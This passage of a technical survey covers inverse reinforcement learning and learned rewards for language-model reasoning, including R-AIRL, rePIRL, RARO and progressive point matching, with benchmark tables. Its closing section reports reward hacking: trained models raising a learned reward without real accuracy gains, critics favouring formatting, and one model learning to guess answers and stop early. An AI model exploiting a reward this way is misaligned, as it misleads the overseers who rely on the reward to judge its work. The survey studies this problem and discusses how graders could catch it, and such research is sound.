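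For language models, behavioural cloning is usually called *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT). It trains the model to give a high probability to each token of the expert's solution. As with a cloned robot policy, a model that makes a mistake has to continue from text unlike anything in the demonstrations. But expert resets are much easier than in robotics, because the first half of an expert's solution can go into the prompt.

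A designer can set a reward for each token, each step or each whole answer. The most common choice is an *outcome reward* of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, which requires an automatic checker. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) point out in *Escaping the Verifier* that analytical writing, open-ended research and financial analysis lack such a checker but have plenty of expert examples. People can compare answers instead, but this is slow and expensive. A reward learned from expert solutions could replace the checker. It could also help where a checker exists, since an outcome reward gives 0 to a long attempt that fails only on its last line.

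Most of the experiments below train the model by comparing several of its answers to the same prompt. In GRPO, a widely used algorithm, an answer's *advantage* is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Every token in the answer usually gets the same advantage. If all the answers earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from them, as with the groups of imagined attempts in WoVR+.

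### Supervised fine-tuning as a form of IRL

Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, prove that SFT is a special case of IQ-Learn, the IRL method that did well in the ant mazes. IQ-Learn learns a function $Q(s,a)$, from which both a policy and a reward follow:

$$V(s) = \log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}, \qquad \pi_Q(a \mid s) = e^{Q(s,a)-V(s)}, \qquad r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s').$$

In a language model, the $Q$ values are the *logits*, the raw scores for each possible next token. With no discounting and no penalty on the reward, IQ-Learn maximises

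$$J(Q) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big(Q(s_t,a_t) - V(s_{t+1})\big)\Big] - \mathbb{E}\big[V(s_0)\big].$$

Adding and subtracting $V(s_t)$ in each term turns the sum into

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\log\pi_Q(a_t \mid s_t) + V(s_0) - V(s_T).$$

The value of a finished answer, $V(s_T)$, is zero, and $V(s_0)$ cancels with the last term of $J(Q)$. This leaves only the log-probability of the expert's tokens, which SFT maximises.

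A fine-tuned model therefore contains a reward for every token, but only up to potential-based shaping. Adding the same number to all the logits in one state changes $V$ and the reward, but not the probabilities or the SFT loss. Li, Vu and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by using $\log\pi(a \mid s)$ as the reward. It equals $r(s,a)$ shaped by the potential $V$, an identity that CoPT-AIL also relies on.

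They also prove that the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the policy. This proof assumes a strongly convex penalty on the reward. The equivalence with SFT omits that penalty, so the two results don't apply to the same setting.

A log-probability is never positive, so using it as a reward favours short answers. If each token has a probability of 0.5, a 10-token answer earns −6.9 and a 100-token answer earns −69. To correct this, the method subtracts the log-probability from a copy of the model saved halfway through fine-tuning:

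$$\hat r(s,a) = \log\pi_{\text{SFT}}(a \mid s) - \log\pi_{\text{half}}(a \mid s).$$

A token receives a reward of 0.18 if its probability rose from 0.5 to 0.6 in the second half of fine-tuning, and −0.92 if it fell from 0.05 to 0.02. When the researchers changed an overtime rate from 1.2 to 2.2 in one worked solution, the reward dropped at the wrong digit and changed little at most other tokens.

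They then trained the fine-tuned model further on this reward, weighting each token by the sum of the rewards from that point to the end of the answer. The experiments used four pretrained models and 100,000 demonstrations of general instruction-following, and the second phase added no new prompts. GPT-4o compared each model's answers with those of the SFT model it started from. The table shows the percentage of comparisons each further-trained model won, averaged over three benchmarks, with 50 meaning no improvement.

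| Reward | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token rewards | 61.9 | 57.4 | 60.3 | 64.1 |
| Same total, given at the end | 59.7 | 54.8 | 47.9 | 62.7 |
| Token rewards with $V$ removed | 59.3 | 55.3 | 52.7 | 60.6 |
| No halfway copy | 47.4 | 45.7 | 42.5 | 49.2 |

Training on the token rewards improved all four models. Removing $V$ to recover the unshaped reward made the results worse, which is consistent with SFT leaving $V$ undetermined. Without the halfway copy, every model did worse than before the extra training.

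Without discounting, the rewards in the first two rows push the policy in the same direction on average, because a token can't affect rewards that came before it. Giving the reward at the end mainly makes the updates noisier. For Mistral, the extra noise may have turned a clear gain into a small loss.

### R-AIRL: sparse, interval and dense rewards

*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) adapts AIRL to written reasoning. Its method, R-AIRL, trains a critic alongside the policy. The critic is a language model whose output layer scores each token instead of predicting the next one.

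A critic trained only to separate expert text from model text could do so from the expert's style alone. R-AIRL therefore also counts the model's own solutions as good if they reach the expert's final answer. The bad examples are solutions with a different final answer and expert solutions with deliberate errors. As in AIRL, the reward for token $t$ is $\log p_t - \log(1-p_t)$, where $p_t$ is now the critic's probability that the token belongs to a good solution.

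Matching the final answers raised the share of problems a 3-billion-parameter model solved on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 31% to 56%. The method needs no separate checker, but comparing final answers is itself a form of checking. This comparison works because the test problems have short answers, and it would be much harder to apply to an essay.

The researchers compared three critics. The *sparse* critic scores only the last token, the *interval* critic every 15th token, and the *dense* critic every token. Tokens without a score take the next available score. The algorithm then averages the scores over the answer and gives every token the same advantage, so even the dense reward doesn't assign credit to individual steps during policy training.

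The next table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. MMLU-Pro covers many academic subjects, and MedReason consists of medical exam questions.

| Training | GSM8K | MMLU-Pro | MedReason |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 71.1 | 49.7 | 70.8 |
| R-AIRL, sparse | 85.6 | 49.1 | 71.2 |
| R-AIRL, interval | 78.1 | 46.9 | 70.6 |
| R-AIRL, dense | 64.2 | 45.6 | 70.3 |
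| Outcome reward from a checker | 88.0 | 53.0 | 74.6 |

Sparse rewards worked best for training. They gave the best R-AIRL result in seven of the nine model-benchmark combinations, and also beat SFT in seven. Only the gains on GSM8K were clearly larger than the statistical uncertainty. Fanconi and colleagues attribute the poor results of dense rewards to the critic's mistakes on individual tokens, which make the reward noisier.

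The critic can also choose among finished answers. The researchers sampled 16 answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward, which improved accuracy in 26 of 27 cases. The average gain was 2.4 percentage points with sparse rewards, 4.3 with interval rewards and 4.5 with dense rewards. But the policies trained on sparse rewards were usually more accurate before reranking. After reranking, sparse rewards had the best result in five of nine combinations and interval rewards in four.

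Dense rewards located errors most precisely. The researchers inserted one mistake into each of a set of correct GSM8K solutions and looked for the largest drop in reward. With dense rewards, the drop was within one token of the mistake in 48% to 66% of cases, compared with about 12% by chance. The highest reported figure, 86.1%, is for an interval reward, where the drop only had to fall in the right group of 15 tokens and would do so about 56% of the time by chance. The inserted mistakes were similar to those in the critic's training data, so errors that a model makes by itself may be harder to find.

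### rePIRL: a learned reward alongside a checker

Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *rePIRL*, start from maximum entropy IRL. Its gradient compares the expert with the best policy for the current reward, which for a language model would mean summing over every possible text. rePIRL instead samples answers from the current policy and gives each answer $\tau$ the weight

$$w(\tau) = \frac{e^{r(\tau)}}{\pi(\tau)},$$

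so that high-reward answers count for more if the policy seldom produces them.

The reward model is a second copy of the base model with an extra output that scores each token. Training raises the average token score of expert solutions and lowers that of the model's failed attempts. As in R-AIRL, the model's correct solutions are added to the expert solutions. Averaging token scores instead of summing them is meant to reduce *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high reward by exploiting flaws in the reward.

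The experiments used 7,000 mathematics problems and 7,000 coding problems, each with four solutions by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The table shows average accuracy in percent on five mathematics and two coding benchmarks. PRIME, one of the baselines, learns token rewards from the outcomes of the model's own attempts, without expert demonstrations.

| Method | Qwen2.5-3B, maths | Qwen2.5-3B, coding | Qwen3-4B, maths | Qwen3-4B, coding |
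|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 28.4 | 22.5 | 30.5 | 34.0 |
| Behavioural cloning | 20.6 | 21.4 | 25.7 | 31.5 |
| PRIME | 29.9 | 25.2 | 39.3 | 31.1 |
| Outcome reward only | 31.7 | 24.1 | 38.4 | 35.5 |
| rePIRL | 33.5 | 27.7 | 41.6 | 39.8 |

Cloning made both models worse than before training, while rePIRL had the highest average in every column. However, these runs also used a checker. The outcome reward had a weight of 1, and the learned reward only 0.05 or 0.1.

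The smaller model's gain in mathematics is also fragile. It is 2.8 percentage points over the outcome reward alone in the paper's text, but 1.8 in its table. Most of that gain comes from AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, where rePIRL solved three and the baseline solved one.

Tests of the learned reward alone are more relevant to tasks without a checker. When Wu, Zhu and colleagues removed the outcome reward from policy training, the smaller model still gained 13.6 points on MATH-500, a standard set of math problems. They also froze the reward model and used it to train a new policy, which did about as well as one trained with a checker. The reward can therefore be reused, unlike GAIL's final discriminator. On problems the base model couldn't solve, accuracy rose early in training with the learned reward but barely changed with the outcome reward.

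rePIRL scores every token, and the main experiments don't compare this with other granularities. Its good results with token scores don't conflict with the weak results of R-AIRL's dense reward, since the outcome reward provided most of the training signal.

### RARO: comparing whole answers

RARO, the method of Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, avoids the problem of dividing the reward. Its critic receives a question and two answers, one from the expert and one from the model, and reasons about them before picking the one it judges to be the expert's or declaring a tie. The model earns 1 if the critic picks its answer and a smaller fixed reward for a tie. The critic earns 1 for correctly identifying the expert's answer. A single language model plays both roles.

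The critic doesn't see the reasoning behind either answer. RARO therefore needs only questions with expert answers, while R-AIRL needs the expert's reasoning too.

Comparing two answers also makes training more stable. Once the model matches the expert, a critic that sees one answer at a time gives equally good answers a reward of 0 or 1 at random. If the critic can declare a tie, they can all receive the same reward, such as 0.6. On DeepMath, a collection of difficult mathematics problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 41.3% accuracy with the full method, 38.6% without ties, 36.9% without the comparison and 35.9% without the critic's reasoning.

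The next table compares RARO with the best baseline that uses no checker, and with an outcome reward where one is available. In Countdown, the model must combine four numbers to make 24.

| Task and model size | Best baseline without a checker | RARO | Outcome reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5B | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath, 1.5B | 37.7% | 41.3% | 50.9% |
| DeepMath, 3B | 43.1% | 49.1% | 55.8% |
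| DeepMath, 7B | 49.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poetry, 7B | 5.9% | 25.0% | — |

For poetry, the figures show how often GPT-5 preferred the model's poem to the expert's. This is the only task here that really lacks a checker. The result is encouraging, but a human panel might judge the poems differently.

On DeepMath, RARO outperformed the baselines at every model size but scored 6.7 to 9.6 points lower than training with a checker. The critic can also run a knockout tournament between several answers to the same question. With 16 answers, this raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy to 53.6%.

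A reward for whole answers doesn't help with the early stages of a very hard problem. If the critic correctly classifies all the model's answers as the model's rather than an expert's, they all get a reward of 0, and the model can't learn which attempt got furthest.

### Progressive point matching

*Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (Fu, Frans et al., 2026) presents a method that rewards partial progress towards the answer, using a single reference solution for each problem as the demonstration. The method isn't inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), because it constructs the reward from the demonstration by a fixed procedure instead of inferring it.

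The procedure has two parts. Before training, a language model does the following for each problem:

1. List the intermediate results in the reference solution, called *reasoning points*. The last point is the final answer.
2. Mark which points are prerequisites of others.

During training, the algorithm then repeats these steps:

1. Let the policy attempt the problem, and divide the attempt into segments. These are turns in a conversation or, in ordinary text, four equal parts of the token budget.
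2. After each segment, have a judge model read the attempt so far and mark the points it contains.
3. Also count any point as reached if later points that depend on it have been reached.
4. Reward each segment for the increase in the number of points reached.

If $\phi(s)$ is the number of points reached in state $s$, the reward for a segment that leads from $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$ is

$$\hat r_t = \phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_t).$$

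For example, suppose a reference solution finds the price of a pencil, the number of pencils, the total cost and the cost after a discount. One attempt finds the first three but gets the discount wrong, so it earns 3. Another attempt takes a shortcut and writes only the correct final answer. Without step 3, it would earn 1, less than the failed attempt. With step 3, the correct final answer means the other points also count as reached, so the attempt earns 4.

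### Why the best policy is the same as for the outcome reward

Suppose there are $n$ points and an attempt starts with none of them. The rewards over the attempt add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big(\phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_t)\big) = \phi(s_T).$$

If the attempt reaches the final answer, every other point counts as reached, so $\phi(s_T) = n$. Otherwise the final answer is missing, so $\phi(s_T) \le n-1$. A policy therefore has an expected return of $n$ only if it reaches the final answer with probability 1.

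The expected outcome reward is the probability of reaching the answer, so it is at most 1. If some policy always reaches the answer, the best policies under either reward are exactly those that always reach it.

The result may not hold when no policy succeeds every time, because unfinished attempts keep their partial credit, as in the drawer task. Fu, Frans and colleagues acknowledge that if the token limit is too short to finish a problem, the best policy under their reward simply collects as many points as it can.

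The proof also requires the final answer to give credit for every point. But the prompt for building the prerequisite graph tells the language model not to let a final answer replace specific derivations. Unless another part of the program adds the missing credit, some correct solutions will earn less than $n$. Most experiments included an outcome reward, which makes this problem less serious.

### Signal and noise in long problems

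The main argument for partial credit is statistical. In reinforcement learning, each attempt gives a noisy estimate of how to change the policy. The *signal-to-noise ratio* is the size of the average estimate divided by the standard deviation of the estimates.

Fu, Frans and colleagues analyse a problem with $n$ points, where the model reaches each point with probability $p$ once it has reached all the prerequisites. With an outcome reward, only a fraction $p^n$ of attempts succeed, and the rest contribute nothing. The average estimate is of order $np^{n-1}$ and its standard deviation is of order $np^{(n-2)/2}$, so the ratio is of order

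$$p^{n/2}.$$

With *whole-trajectory credit*, every token in an attempt gets a reward equal to the fraction of points reached. Under some conditions on the prerequisite graph, the ratio is then of order $n^{-1/2}$. It still falls as problems get longer, because each step's reward also depends on chance in all the other steps, but it falls much more slowly.

With $p = 0.8$, the two ratios are as follows, up to constant factors:

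| Points | Outcome reward | Whole-trajectory credit |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| 60 | 0.001 | 0.13 |

Averaging over $N$ attempts multiplies the ratio by $\sqrt N$. For 20 points, bringing the ratio to 1 would take about 87 attempts with an outcome reward and 20 with whole-trajectory credit. For 60 points, it would take about 650,000 with an outcome reward and 60 with whole-trajectory credit.

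Giving each turn separate credit does better still. The ratio then grows like $\sqrt n$ if the points are independent, and stays roughly constant as $n$ grows if each point depends on the one before. It is lower for some graphs, such as those where one unlikely step opens up many points at once, and in the worst case it is only of order $n^{-1/2}$.

The model may learn some stages better than others even when the overall ratio is good. In a chain of 60 points with $p = 0.8$, only about two in a million attempts reach the last point, so nearly all the signal comes from the early points.

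### Results on synthetic and hard mathematics

The first experiments used two tasks that match the theory's extremes. One consists of several independent Countdown puzzles, and the other is a sequence of matrix operations in which each depends on the last. On both tasks, training with turn credit was faster than training with an outcome reward, and its advantage grew with the number of turns. This growth was slower on the matrix task, as the theory predicts.

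GSM-Infinite generates arithmetic word problems of a chosen length. The table shows the percentage of problems solved after training on 400 million tokens. Verifree rewards reasoning that makes the reference solution more likely, and the correctness judge rewards each logically valid segment.

| Reward | 8 operations | 16 operations | 24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 13.4 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
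| Outcome | 68.4 | 8.4 | 9.1 |
| Verifree | 82.8 | 12.6 | 9.8 |
| Correctness judge | 32.9 | 7.5 | 8.0 |
| Point matching, whole trajectory | 75.8 | 33.4 | 8.9 |
| Point matching, per segment | 65.2 | 41.5 | 19.1 |

Segment credit had no advantage on short problems but was clearly the best on longer ones. The correctness judge did badly at every length, probably because a step can be valid without getting closer to the answer.

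At 24 operations, removing the outcome reward and keeping only point matching lowered success from 19.1% to 6.3%, close to the base model's rate. The researchers suggest that the outcome reward teaches the model to format its answer correctly and finish within the token limit.

On real mathematics problems that the model could sometimes solve, the method was no better than the alternatives overall. The model trained with it on the Polaris dataset solved 45.9% of the test problems, compared with 46.1% when trained with Verifree and 44.1% with an outcome reward. On AIME 2025, the model scored 53.5% when trained with the method and 56.0% with the outcome reward.

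The clearest gains came on POPE-hard, a set of 382 problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts. On these problems, point matching used no outcome reward. The next table shows results with token limits of about 4,000 in training and about 16,000 in testing. POPE, a rival method, puts the beginning of the reference solution into half the prompts, which is a form of expert reset.

| Method | Solved in one attempt | Solved at least once in eight |
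|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.4% | 2.3% |
| Outcome reward | 0.4% | 2.3% |
| POPE | 1.2% | 6.3% |
| Point matching, reference order required | 0.04% | 3.2% |
| Point matching, no credit for skipped points | 2.1% | 9.3% |
| Point matching | 3.5% | 14.8% |

The model learned nothing from the outcome reward because none of its training attempts succeeded. Point matching did better than POPE, but the two methods address different obstacles, and the researchers didn't test them together. Requiring the points to appear in the reference order removed most of the benefit. Order is less strict in proofs, where two lemmas can often be proved in either order, than in physical tasks such as opening a drawer before putting an object in it.

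Credit for skipped points mattered less with a training limit of about 8,000 tokens. At that limit, the full method solved 3.9% of problems in one attempt, and the version without this credit solved 4.1%. Even the best results leave most of these problems unsolved. The experiments also don't cover long agent tasks, such as extended coding projects, which Fu, Frans and colleagues leave for future work.

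### When models exploit learned rewards

When Fanconi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on MMLU-Pro, the learned reward sometimes rose without a lasting gain in accuracy on new questions, especially with denser rewards. The critic's accuracy also fell towards 50%, which in adversarial imitation normally suggests that the model has matched the expert. In an extreme case, the same model scored 38.4% on GSM8K with dense rewards, compared with 70.1% with SFT.

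Part of the problem is that a critic can reward the wrong features. In the GSM8K experiment without matching of final answers, the reward correlated more with correct formatting (0.28) than with correct answers (0.18). With matching and deliberate errors in the training data, the correlation with formatting fell to 0.11 and the correlation with correct answers rose to 0.54. This critic was much better, but a policy could still gain reward in ways that had little to do with answering correctly.

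Point matching is weak in a different way because its judge credits a correct intermediate result even if the reasoning behind it is unsound, so a model could earn reward by guessing. The judge also doesn't withdraw the credit if the model later contradicts the result. On POPE-hard, with the longer training limit, the model did learn to guess an answer and stop early, which the researchers attribute to pressure to finish within the limit.

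Human oversight therefore needs a measure of success that the learned reward doesn't influence. Fanconi and colleagues used benchmarks with known answers, so they could choose which version of each model to keep by checking its accuracy. Where answers can't be checked automatically, people would have to grade a sample at intervals during training. With 200 answers graded each time, the margin of error would be about seven percentage points. The graders would notice a collapse like the one on GSM8K, but could easily miss a loss of four points, which is how much lower Llama 3.1 scored on MMLU-Pro with the sparse reward than with SFT.

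The graders would also need to read the reasoning, since a correct answer can follow from a bad argument. They could use a dense reward to find suspicious steps. But if the policy has learned to exploit that reward, the steps that most need checking may have high scores, so some of the sample should be random.
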